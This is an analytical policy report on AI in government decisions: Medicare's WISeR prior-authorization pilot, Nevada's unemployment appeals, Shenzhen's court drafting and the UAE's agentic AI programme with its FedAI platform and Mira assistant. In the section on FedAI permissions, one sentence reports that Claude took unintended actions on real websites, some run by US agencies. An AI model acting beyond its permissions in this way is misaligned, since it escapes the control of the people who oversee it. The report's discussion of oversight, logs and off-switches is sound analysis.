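EFF's records from other states show that two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix Health, which handles Washington, refused more requests than it approved. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests. Those insurers review many other treatments, and CMS chose the WISeR services because it considers them prone to misuse, so a higher refusal rate is not necessarily wrong.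 A rate above 50 per cent still needs an explanation, and according to Hanson, CMS asked Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions".

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling requests in Ohio, told CMS that its software was not fully ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The early approvals in Ohio are therefore not evidence of the AI's quality.

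Later approval rates will be hard to compare with these because, since mid-2026, doctors with a good record have been able to get an exemption from review. CMS had planned to require an approval rate of 90 per cent, while Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* gives a threshold of 80 per cent. If half of all requests come from doctors with a 95 per cent approval rate and half from doctors with a 60 per cent rate, the overall rate is 77.5 per cent. Once the first group is exempt, the rate for the remaining requests is 60 per cent, even if reviewers judge every case as before.

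#### Do the clinicians change the result?

Critics say that AI is refusing care. CMS replies that licensed clinicians make all the decisions not to pay, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring. EFF counters that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. Both can be true, and measuring how often the clinicians disagree with the software would show whether they are.

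According to Humata's slides, the AI approved 88 per cent of the cases that should have been approved and sent the other 12 per cent to a clinician, with a cover sheet suggesting that something was missing. At that rate, if 800 of 1,000 requests deserved approval, the AI would approve 704 and pass on 96. If it also passed on all 200 requests that deserved refusal, clinicians would receive 296 files, about a third of which should be approved.

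Competent reviewers would therefore overrule the software in roughly 32 per cent of the cases they see. If they overruled it in only 5 per cent, they would approve at most 15 of the 96 valid requests and wrongly refuse at least 81 patients. A low override rate is reassuring only if the software is rarely wrong about the cases it sends to reviewers. Neither Humata's slides nor EFF's account of the released records gives the actual override rate.

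Humata wants to cut the time clinicians spend on each request by more than half, partly by directing them to the criteria the patient does not seem to meet. A faster review can be just as good, but a nurse who reads only the marked pages may miss a note elsewhere in the file that settles whether the patient meets a criterion.

Doctors at the private insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment request over two months, according to a 2023 ProPublica report cited by KFF Health News. That is too little time to read a medical file. Amy Killelea of Georgetown University told KFF Health News that what counts as "meaningful human review" is somewhat ambiguous. CMS could reduce the ambiguity by publishing each company's median review time per refusal.

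CMS could learn more from a small experiment in which each company hides the AI's cover sheet from its clinicians in a random 5 per cent of the cases that reach them. If clinicians refused 60 per cent of requests with the cover sheet and 45 per cent without it, the 15-point difference would be the effect of the AI's advice on their decisions.

Appeals are a weaker test because, as KFF found, insurers' refusals are rarely appealed. KFF also found that 67 per cent of appealed Medicare Advantage refusals are reversed. If patients appealed 100 of 1,000 refusals and won 67 times, at least 6.7 per cent of all the refusals were wrong. The true share could be as high as 96.7 per cent, since nobody would have re-examined the other 900. CMS collects the outcomes of WISeR appeals but does not seem to have published them.

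#### Delays

Many of the complaints so far are about delays. CMS expects the companies to answer within 72 hours, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. Hanson reports that in early February 2026 CMS told Genzeon, which handles New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Later that month CMS learned that Zyter, which handles Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said these had not affected the clinical reviews.

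CMS told members of Congress that answers took from less than a day to about three days. The members objected that this seems to count only the company's own work (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). A doctor also needs a tracking number before submitting the claim. PYMNTS reports that Medicare refused to pay some Arizona doctors who had an approval but no number yet.

The harm from the delays is harder to judge. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Ohio providers described patients crying in pain while they waited. These accounts come from people with a strong interest in ending the pilot, and Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. But waiting several weeks with a fractured vertebra is itself a harm,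 even if the procedure is eventually approved.

#### Patients who never get a refusal

Refusal rates also exclude people who give up before making a request. A study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026, avoids this problem by counting procedures instead of requests. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the results for the first six months in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Epidural steroid injections fell by 7 per cent in the six states and rose by 14 per cent elsewhere. The other targeted services fell by 22 per cent in those states and by 4 per cent elsewhere.

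Services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but left out showed no significant change, so WISeR likely caused the drop. The data also cover patients who are not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger than the measured drop.

The effect faded between the first and second quarters. Doctors may have learned how to document their requests, or patients may have had their postponed treatments in the spring. The study could not determine whether the missing procedures were wasteful. If somebody like Curry skips an injection because of the drive, that counts as a saving whether or not the injection was needed.

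#### Congress and the courts

The strongest legal challenge so far concerns how CMS introduced the WISeR pilot. GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that CMS should have sent Congress the notice announcing the pilot before the notice took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. The decision did not stop the pilot, but it allowed Congress to hold a special vote on repeal. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up Senator Ron Wyden's repeal resolution.

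The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on federal funding for WISeR a month earlier. The bill containing the ban stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could still include a ban. More than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to wind WISeR down by the end of the year, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

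EFF's lawsuit seeks records and will not decide whether the pilot is lawful, but it has produced most of the detailed evidence about how the companies perform. One of the released documents, a plan from June 2025, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. CMS had justified the first set of services partly by saying that patients could safely wait for them, which is not true of an air ambulance.

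### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In September 2024 Gizmodo reported that Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google AI system in unemployment benefit appeals. The system would read the hearing transcript and case documents, then recommend a result and draft the ruling. Officials hoped to cut the time for writing a ruling from several hours to five minutes in some cases, and to clear a backlog from the COVID-19 pandemic.

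Suppose a warehouse worker loses his job after missing three shifts, and the department refuses him benefits for misconduct. He appeals, saying his supervisor had approved the absence. At the hearing, the supervisor says she does not remember the conversation. A referee, the official who decides the appeal, has to judge whom to believe and whether missing the shifts was misconduct.

The draft might state that the supervisor "denied approving the absence". This small change from what she said turns a gap in her memory into evidence against the worker. The worker may well win if the referee notices the error, but otherwise the referee signs a ruling that reads well and relies on testimony nobody gave. The referee has full formal authority in both cases, and the system stays at level 3.

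Rereading the transcript is the surest way to catch such an error. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's hearing produces about 9,000 words, which take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A referee who finishes the review in five minutes has relied on memory, the draft or a quick search for one passage. Memory might be enough on the day of the hearing, but it is much less reliable for a case from a backlog.

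Nevada Legal Services, which represents people in these appeals, raised a similar objection, telling Gizmodo that the state would save the time it hoped for only if the review was cursory. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said that no AI-written decision would go out without human review, which leaves open how long each review would take.

It is unclear whether referees have used the system in real appeals. No public figures appear to exist for its error rate, the review time per case or the share of drafts that referees reject. If the department uses the system as planned, it should be able to produce the rejection figure, because officials said they would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with a recommendation. The software could also record how long each draft was open before the referee signed it.

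Another useful figure is the share of appeals that workers win. If it fell from 40 to 30 per cent for similar cases after Nevada adopted the system, the drafts would probably be influencing the referees, even if every referee felt free to reject them. Nevada could test this properly by using the system for a random half of its new appeals.

An error at this stage can be hard to correct. The worker could appeal to the state's Board of Review and then to court. A Nevada court can reject a finding that no evidence supports, but it generally does not reassess which witness was more believable. Most people who have lost a warehouse job also cannot afford a lawyer to compare the ruling with the transcript.

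### Judgments in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began using a system based on a large language model in June 2024. It helps judges at most stages of a case, from first reviewing the file to drafting the judgment.

In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued an opinion on the use of AI by courts. It bars AI from deciding cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. They may decline the AI's help or stop using it at any time. Formal authority therefore stays entirely with the judge, and drafting a judgment for the judge to sign is level 3 work.

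*How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?*, a 2024 paper by the legal scholars John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, describes a practice in which the judge first decides the result, the model then writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons. Under Nevada's plan, the software would instead recommend the result.

In a hypothetical case, a lender sues for 200,000 yuan. The borrower says he has already repaid 50,000 in cash, but his only proof is a text message containing the phrase "the money from last week". The judge decides that the message is too vague and enters a result for the lender. The model then generates a long explanation of why the message does not prove repayment, though it could have generated an equally fluent argument for the opposite conclusion if the judge had decided the other way.

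Deciding before the model writes protects the judge from simply adopting the model's opinion. But, as with AI-drafted regulations, a judge who does not write the argument loses a chance to notice that it does not hold together. Liu and Li argue that this sequence may reinforce what judges already believe and so amplify their errors, although their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence. The court could restore the chance to notice a flawed argument by having the model write the best case for each side before the judge decides.

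The judge's first decision may not be fully independent of the software either. If the system has already summarised the file and listed the disputed issues, it has influenced what the judge thinks is important. A summary that leaves out the text message would make the borrower's defence look like an unsupported claim, and the judge might reject it without opening the original.

Override rates are therefore a poor measure in Shenzhen. Judges might accept nearly all the drafts because the drafts only carry out their own decisions. Two better measures would be how often judges change the result after reading a draft and how often they open the original documents behind a summary. The court does not appear to publish either figure, or the time judges spend on each draft.

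Reversals on appeal could provide some of the missing evidence, since parties to a lawsuit have more reason to appeal than a patient who has missed an injection. A fair comparison would need similar cases decided with and without AI assistance, because judges may use the system mostly for simple disputes that rarely lead to a successful appeal.

The Shenzhen Intermediate Court hears appeals from the city's district courts, and its judgment usually ends the case. If the judges at both levels work from summaries by the same model, they may both miss the borrower's text message, and a low reversal rate would then look like evidence of accuracy. Appeal judges could guard against this by reading the borrower's evidence before the system's summary.

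## The UAE plan to run half of its government on AI agents

The UAE's federal government wants to use AI agents in half of its work, from tax audits to passport renewals, by the spring of 2028. This is the widest programme of its kind announced so far. Medicare, Nevada and Shenzhen each chose only one kind of decision for AI to work on.

The UAE has not yet carried out most of the plan. By early December 2026 the government had launched four agents, approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, and set a date for a public assistant called Mira. It describes the programme as a whole in much bolder terms than it does the individual agents.

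### The steps so far

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced a target at a cabinet meeting on 23 April 2026 to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice-president and a brother of the UAE's president, oversees the programme. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out.

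| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2026 | Cabinet meeting announces the 50 per cent target | A target and a two-year deadline |
| 18 May | Cabinet approves the phase-one services and training for 80,000 employees | A list of services to convert |
| 20 May | Government launches the first four agents | Agents for staff, with no published results |
| June | 50 federal entities begin a 90-day sprint | One chosen service or operation each |
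| June | Two central bodies set themselves a target of 75 per cent | A higher target |
| September | Ministerial council reviews the second phase | Priorities, and a move to implementation |
| 25 November | Cabinet approves the strategy and FedAI | Targets and a shared platform |
| 27 November | Government names FedAI's first 17 partners | A list of suppliers |
| March 2027 | Mira is due to open | Nothing for the public to use yet |

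Most of the 50 entities probably finished the June sprint with a plan for an agent rather than a working one. Zawya reports that each entity had to launch its chosen service or operation within 90 days, but the last of the sprint's three phases was "implementation planning", in which staff define requirements and draw up initial plans. When the council met in September, the results of the first phase were mainly training, a survey of government work and a set of priorities. The entities' submitted projects would launch in the next phase, according to Middle East AI News.

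The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs chose the 75 per cent target (Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*). The programme's two leaders, Sheikh Mansour, who chairs the Court, and Al Gergawi, who heads the ministry, have therefore committed their own organisations to more than the 50 per cent they ask of others. That is fair to the other ministers, but it makes it awkward for them to argue that 50 per cent is too much.

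### What the first four agents do

Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) gives the official description of each agent. The levels in the table are estimates based on those descriptions.

| Agent | Official description | Likely level on the authority scale |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Supports procurement teams and streamlines sourcing | 1 to 3 |
| Tax audit | Improves data verification and tax reviews | 2 |
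| Customer happiness | Gives service staff quick access to information | 1 |
| Technical support | Manages IT services and assists technical teams | 1 to 2, higher if it can change systems itself |

Three of the four descriptions mention the staff the agent helps, and none mentions a decision the agent makes alone. The tax agent's description is the vaguest. Suppose a shop declares sales of 4 million dirhams while customs records show it imported goods worth 6 million. An agent that points out the mismatch to an auditor is at level 2. The shop may have a good explanation, such as a warehouse full of unsold stock, and it takes judgement to decide whether to believe it. An agent that rejected the explanation and issued a tax bill would be at level 5.

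The government's general statements are less consistent. On 12 May, officials told Sheikh Mohammed that the new models would be capable of "making decisions independently", while he spoke of AI that helps to "support decision making" (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*). The programme's Arabic name implies less autonomy than the English one. The newspaper Al Bayan (2026) uses a term for agentic AI that literally means "assistant AI", which describes the first four agents fairly well.

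At the May retreat where the government launched the agents, the state oil company ADNOC gave more figures about its own AI than the government did. Its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, who is also the industry minister, said that it had more than 115 agents in corporate functions such as finance and auditing, that staff had built another 3,000 models for their own jobs, and that "utilisation" had reached 80 per cent over 90 days. It is unclear whether that means 80 per cent of employees, agents or something else. Even so, a usage figure for the tax agent and the share of its findings that auditors reject would be more informative than another target.

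### What "50 per cent" counts

The target covers "sectors, services and operations", which are three different units. The federal government offered 1,633 digital services in 2025 and completed more than 308 million digital transactions, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. If the ten busiest services handled half of the transactions, converting those ten would meet a target based on transactions, although they make up 0.6 per cent of the services. The government could meet a target based on services by converting the 817 least used ones, a change most residents might not notice.

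The government also has to decide when a service counts as converted. An agent could summarise a visa application for an official, or it could grant the visa. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, said 50 per cent is achievable if it means services that AI assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thought problems of trust, governance and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas (Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*).

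The strategy of 25 November seems to move towards Roushdy's easier definition. It refers to models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, services and procedures, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Under that wording, the government could reach its target whether agents made no decisions or thousands a day, and the percentage would look the same. Publishing how much authority agents have in each converted service would remove the ambiguity.

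Some of the strategy's other targets are also unclear. One is to improve "the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent". This could mean 90 per cent fewer errors, which would cut a department's error rate from, say, 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It cannot mean a 90 per cent rise in accuracy for a department that already gets 95 per cent of its decisions right, because its accuracy would then exceed 100 per cent. To measure a fall in errors, the department would need to know its error rate before it adopted the agents, and few public bodies know how many of their decisions are wrong.

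The strategy also aims to halve the time government operations take. This target is easier to measure, but an agency could meet it by quickly refusing difficult applications. The measurement should therefore include all the time until an applicant has a correct decision, including any appeal.

### Judging ministers on speed

For the two years of the programme, the prime minister will judge ministers and the heads of federal bodies partly on how fast they adopt the new system. The other criteria he listed in April were their ability to adopt it, their understanding of the technology and their mastery of AI tools; he did not list error rates or complaints.

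Ministers also have a role in measuring the results. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each entity forms a team under its minister or head, and the team sets targets and the indicators for assessing the change. A minister who will be judged on the results has an obvious reason to prefer indicators that are easy to meet, although it makes sense for local teams to propose indicators because they know their own work best.

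A good argument for a deadline from the prime minister is that it changes officials' incentives. They often postpone new technology because they get the blame if it fails and little credit if it works. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, argues that governments that adopt agents early will lead in competitiveness and that others risk falling further behind. His argument is weaker for public services than for companies, because residents benefit from a service that works regardless of which government had it first, and a government that waits a year can copy what succeeded elsewhere.

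Launching an agent too early mainly harms applicants. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 1 per cent of 400,000 applications a year, and a new agent wrongly refuses 2 per cent. Three more months of testing would bring the agent down to the staff's error rate. If the minister launches it at once, 1,000 more people will be wrongly refused during those three months, while the minister can report converting the service three months sooner.

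A minister in a hurry could also relabel old software as an agent. An online form with a chat window added might count, which would harm nobody but would make the 50 per cent figure meaningless. One remedy for both problems is to count a service only after someone outside the entity has compared the agent with staff on the same cases. The UAE Accountability Authority, the federal audit body, would be well suited to make that comparison.

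The criteria for choosing which operations to convert are more reassuring, because they favour routine acts with fixed conditions that require little judgment. At the June workshop, officials discussed how often an operation occurs, how many people it serves, how clearly the procedure is documented and whether the data are up to date. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that redesigning workflows and policies would be the hardest part and would take years. He considered the country's computing capacity very strong.

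In August, however, the programme expanded into work with few fixed conditions. A new "strategic track" covers policy, foresight, government performance and four other areas (Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026)). It overlaps with the separate plans for AI advisers to the cabinet and the Regulatory Intelligence Office.

### What FedAI centralises

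FedAI is meant to give all federal entities one secure environment for developing and running AI agents. Without it, each entity would buy its own AI models, connect them to its own records and keep its own logs. Entities enter FedAI through a National AI Gateway, where they can find approved suppliers, existing solutions and the technical requirements for connecting them. Al Bayan reports that the government will also host open models itself, which would give staff an alternative to using online tools without supervision.

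An agent at the labour ministry might, for example, have to check whether a worker has a valid residence permit. On a typical platform of this kind, the agent sends its request to the gateway, which identifies the agent and checks that it is authorised to make the request. The gateway then passes the request to the residence register, returns the answer and records the exchange. If the agent needs a language model to read the worker's contract, that request also goes through the gateway.

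The official announcements describe FedAI's models and suppliers in some detail. They are less specific about permissions, logs and who can stop an agent, although these have more effect on how much power the platform gives its operator.

| What a shared platform can centralise | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Experts test each model once for everyone | One flaw affects every entity that uses the model |
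| Permissions | The operator can see and limit what each agent may do | A mistake or a break-in can open many registers |
| Logs | An auditor can follow a case across several entities | Whoever reads the logs learns a great deal about residents and officials |
| The power to switch off | The operator can stop a faulty agent within minutes | One decision or failure can halt services across the government |

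Centralising makes failures happen together, though not necessarily more often. If 50 entities each had a separate system that was down 1 per cent of the time, each would lose about 88 hours a year, mostly at different times. If they shared a platform with the same reliability, each would still lose 88 hours, but all 50 would stop at once. A resident can often wait a day when only the visa system fails. If the systems for visas, medical licences and customs all fail on the same day, a hospital may be unable to bring in either a doctor or the equipment she needs.

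An off-switch is also useful only if people can take over the work. Suppose a permit office had 100 employees handling 10,000 applications a week, and 80 of them moved to other jobs after an agent took over. If the operator then switched the agent off because of an error, the remaining 20 could handle 2,000 applications a week, and the backlog would grow by 8,000 a week. The office would be under strong pressure to turn the faulty agent back on. The government could reduce that pressure by keeping enough trained staff for urgent cases and practising a shutdown once a year.

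Permissions deserve the most care. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. This is good evidence that an agent's permissions matter as much as its instructions. On FedAI, an operator could let the tax agent read customs records but not change them. The cabinet approved a national "zero trust" security policy on the same day as FedAI. Zero trust suits agents well because the system checks every request, including those from inside the network.

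A shared platform could also weaken the protection that officials provide when they refuse unlawful orders. If agents in several offices take their instructions and permissions from one platform, a few administrators could carry out an unlawful order in all of those offices. That makes it more important for somebody outside the chain of command to read the central logs.

The body most likely to oversee the programme is not independent of it. In June the government created the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority from three existing bodies, with Al Olama as chairman. The authority sets standards for AI and checks that federal entities comply, but it also leads the national AI strategy, runs data platforms and reports to the cabinet (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*). Because it promotes the programme, it may find it hard to announce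 that one of the agents is unsafe.

#### The suppliers

The first 17 partners include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and the Canadian AI company Cohere. At least three of the others, G42, Core42 and Presight, belong to the same Abu Dhabi group. Presight also helped write the government's white paper on AI and lawmaking. G42's longtime chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is a brother of the president and Sheikh Mansour. That family tie is another reason to have an outsider check the results.

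Having many suppliers makes it easier to replace one, and hosting open models protects the government if a foreign company withdraws its service. The US State Department had to change its chatbot's models in 2026 because of a political dispute, and a foreign government could face the same problem with less warning. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports a target of running at least 90 per cent of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure. Up to 10 per cent could still run elsewhere, so it matters whether those systems answer questions about opening hours or handle medical records.

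The cabinet also added a section on buying AI to the federal government's financial policies. Such rules could require suppliers to hand over complete logs, announce changes to a model in advance and let the government test each new version before it is put into use.

### Mira

Most residents will encounter the programme through Mira, an AI assistant. It is due to open in March 2027 with services for residence, identity documents, passport renewals, education and health care, and to cover all government services by the end of that year (Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services*). People will be able to describe what they need in their own language. Mira will then use information the government already holds, prepare the documents and coordinate the steps with the responsible entities.

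A Filipino nurse in Sharjah could tell Mira in Tagalog that her residence permit expires in May, without knowing which authority renews it or which forms are required. Mira could find the nurse's employment contract and health insurance, fill in the application and ask her to confirm it. For someone who speaks little Arabic or English, this would be better than searching several websites or paying a typing centre to do it.

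The schedule is ambitious. If "all services" means the 1,633 digital services of 2025, Mira would have to add more than 160 a month from March to December. Ukraine's Diia.AI, by comparison, went from one service to four in its first eight months. Connecting a service that already works online is much easier than building one, and the cabinet has ordered every federal entity to connect within fixed deadlines. But each service has its own exceptions, and somebody has to test what Mira does when a contract is missing or two registers conflict.

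In April the cabinet also approved a policy of collecting data once and sharing it between entities. This will save the nurse from submitting the same contract three times, but a wrong date in one register could then block her permit, her insurance and her child's school place. Mira should show people which records it has used and give them a simple way to correct mistakes.

A harder problem is whether Mira serves the government or the resident. Al Gergawi called it the personal assistant for the UAE government and also said it works for all citizens and residents. These roles can conflict. If Mira notices while preparing the nurse's application that the nurse once overstayed a visa, an assistant working only for the nurse would explain her options before submitting anything, while one working for the government might report the overstay. Estonia's project on personal agents avoids much of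 this conflict by treating the agent as the resident's representative, with permissions the resident can withdraw.

Aisha Bin Bishr argues in an opinion piece that people must control their AI agents (Bin Bishr (2026), in *Mira is a milestone*). Such control matters especially in the UAE, where roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who cannot vote. Most of them need a valid permit to stay, and they can lose their job and home because of a mistake about it.

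*The Mira app is an investment in time itself* (2026), an editorial in the UAE newspaper The National, goes further than Mira's current plan and describes a government that predicts people's needs and meets them before they arise. Reminding the nurse before her permit expires takes only a date from a register, but predicting that she is about to lose her job would mean drawing conclusions from her salary payments or her employer's finances, which many people would rather the government not do.

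Residents should also keep another way to reach an official. A Sky News Arabia headline describes Mira as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. If that means the existing websites and apps will close, people whose requests Mira misinterprets may have no other way to get help.

### Abu Dhabi's own programme

The federal target does not cover the governments of the seven emirates, which run many everyday services themselves. Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate, had its own plan more than a year earlier. Its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 has a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) and calls for automating all government processes and introducing more than 200 AI solutions. The emirate aims to have the first "AI-native" government by 2027.

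Abu Dhabi's goal of automating "all processes" is not necessarily more radical than the federal 50 per cent target, because automation can include software that uses no agent or language model, such as a program that renews a parking permit after payment. Abu Dhabi starts from a strong position because its Tamm app already brings together more than 1,200 services.

The emirate has also launched an initiative with OpenAI to speed up public services. Gulf News describes part of this work as making government rules "AI-readable". If a rule requires cafés to have a permit for a "large" terrace, software can apply it consistently only after somebody defines "large", for instance as more than 20 square metres. Written thresholds would help café owners even if no AI used them. But whoever chooses 20 square metres instead of 30 is making law in a small way, so the emirate should publish the AI-readable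 version and let people object to it.

### Human review, appeal and liability

The programme's stated principle is "human leads, AI enables". Officials presented it at the August workshop with frameworks for classifying tasks, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). A favourable account in The Week (2026) reports that officials remain responsible for setting priorities and making consequential judgements. This leaves open which judgements are consequential. Refusing a visa surely is, but asking for one more document can be too, if the applicant cannot get it before the deadline.

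Under the UAE's general AI guidelines, people should likewise make the final decision, but the guidelines are not binding, as the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026) notes. The country's data protection law is binding and gives people a right to object to automated decisions with serious effects. As of June 2026, the government had not issued the rules needed to apply that law (Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026)). Those rules would be of limited help to the nurse, because the law exempts government bodies that process personal data.

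The government plans firmer rules for health care, and in May the cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in the sector that will cover legal liability and patients' rights. A similar law for public services could give the nurse a right to a reason, a human reviewer and compensation for a wrongful refusal. UAE courts can already annul unlawful administrative decisions, but a claimant has to find out what the agent did and what data it used.

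Outside experts have mostly asked for the same safeguards. Ranjan recommends specifying in advance which decisions agents may make alone, which need human review and which must be led by people. He also wants regular audits for bias, because the population speaks many languages. An expert quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* wants each system to have a named owner who is accountable for it throughout its life. Participants at a roundtable held by the think tank ORF Middle East saw benefits in a single interface for several agencies, but stressed the need for oversight and auditability.

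A commentary in Taipei Times (2026) is much more critical, arguing that governments that adopt autonomous decisions for efficiency give up their accountability, and that citizens have no recourse when a system decides and then changes itself. This overstates the role of the four agents launched so far, which mainly help staff. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, which does not represent the organisation's official view, lists the plan as a possible future risk and records no harm (OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026)). But the commentary describes fairly well what could happen if the government carried out the April announcement literally and added no right of appeal.

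The programme could include human review and still be efficient if officials reviewed only refusals. If agents handled half of the 308 million digital transactions, a ten-minute review of every one would take the full working time of about 15,000 people, at 1,700 hours a year each. Most of these transactions are probably payments and simple requests that need no review. If 2 per cent ended in a refusal, reviewing only those at ten minutes each would take about 300 people, compared with the 80,000 the government is training.
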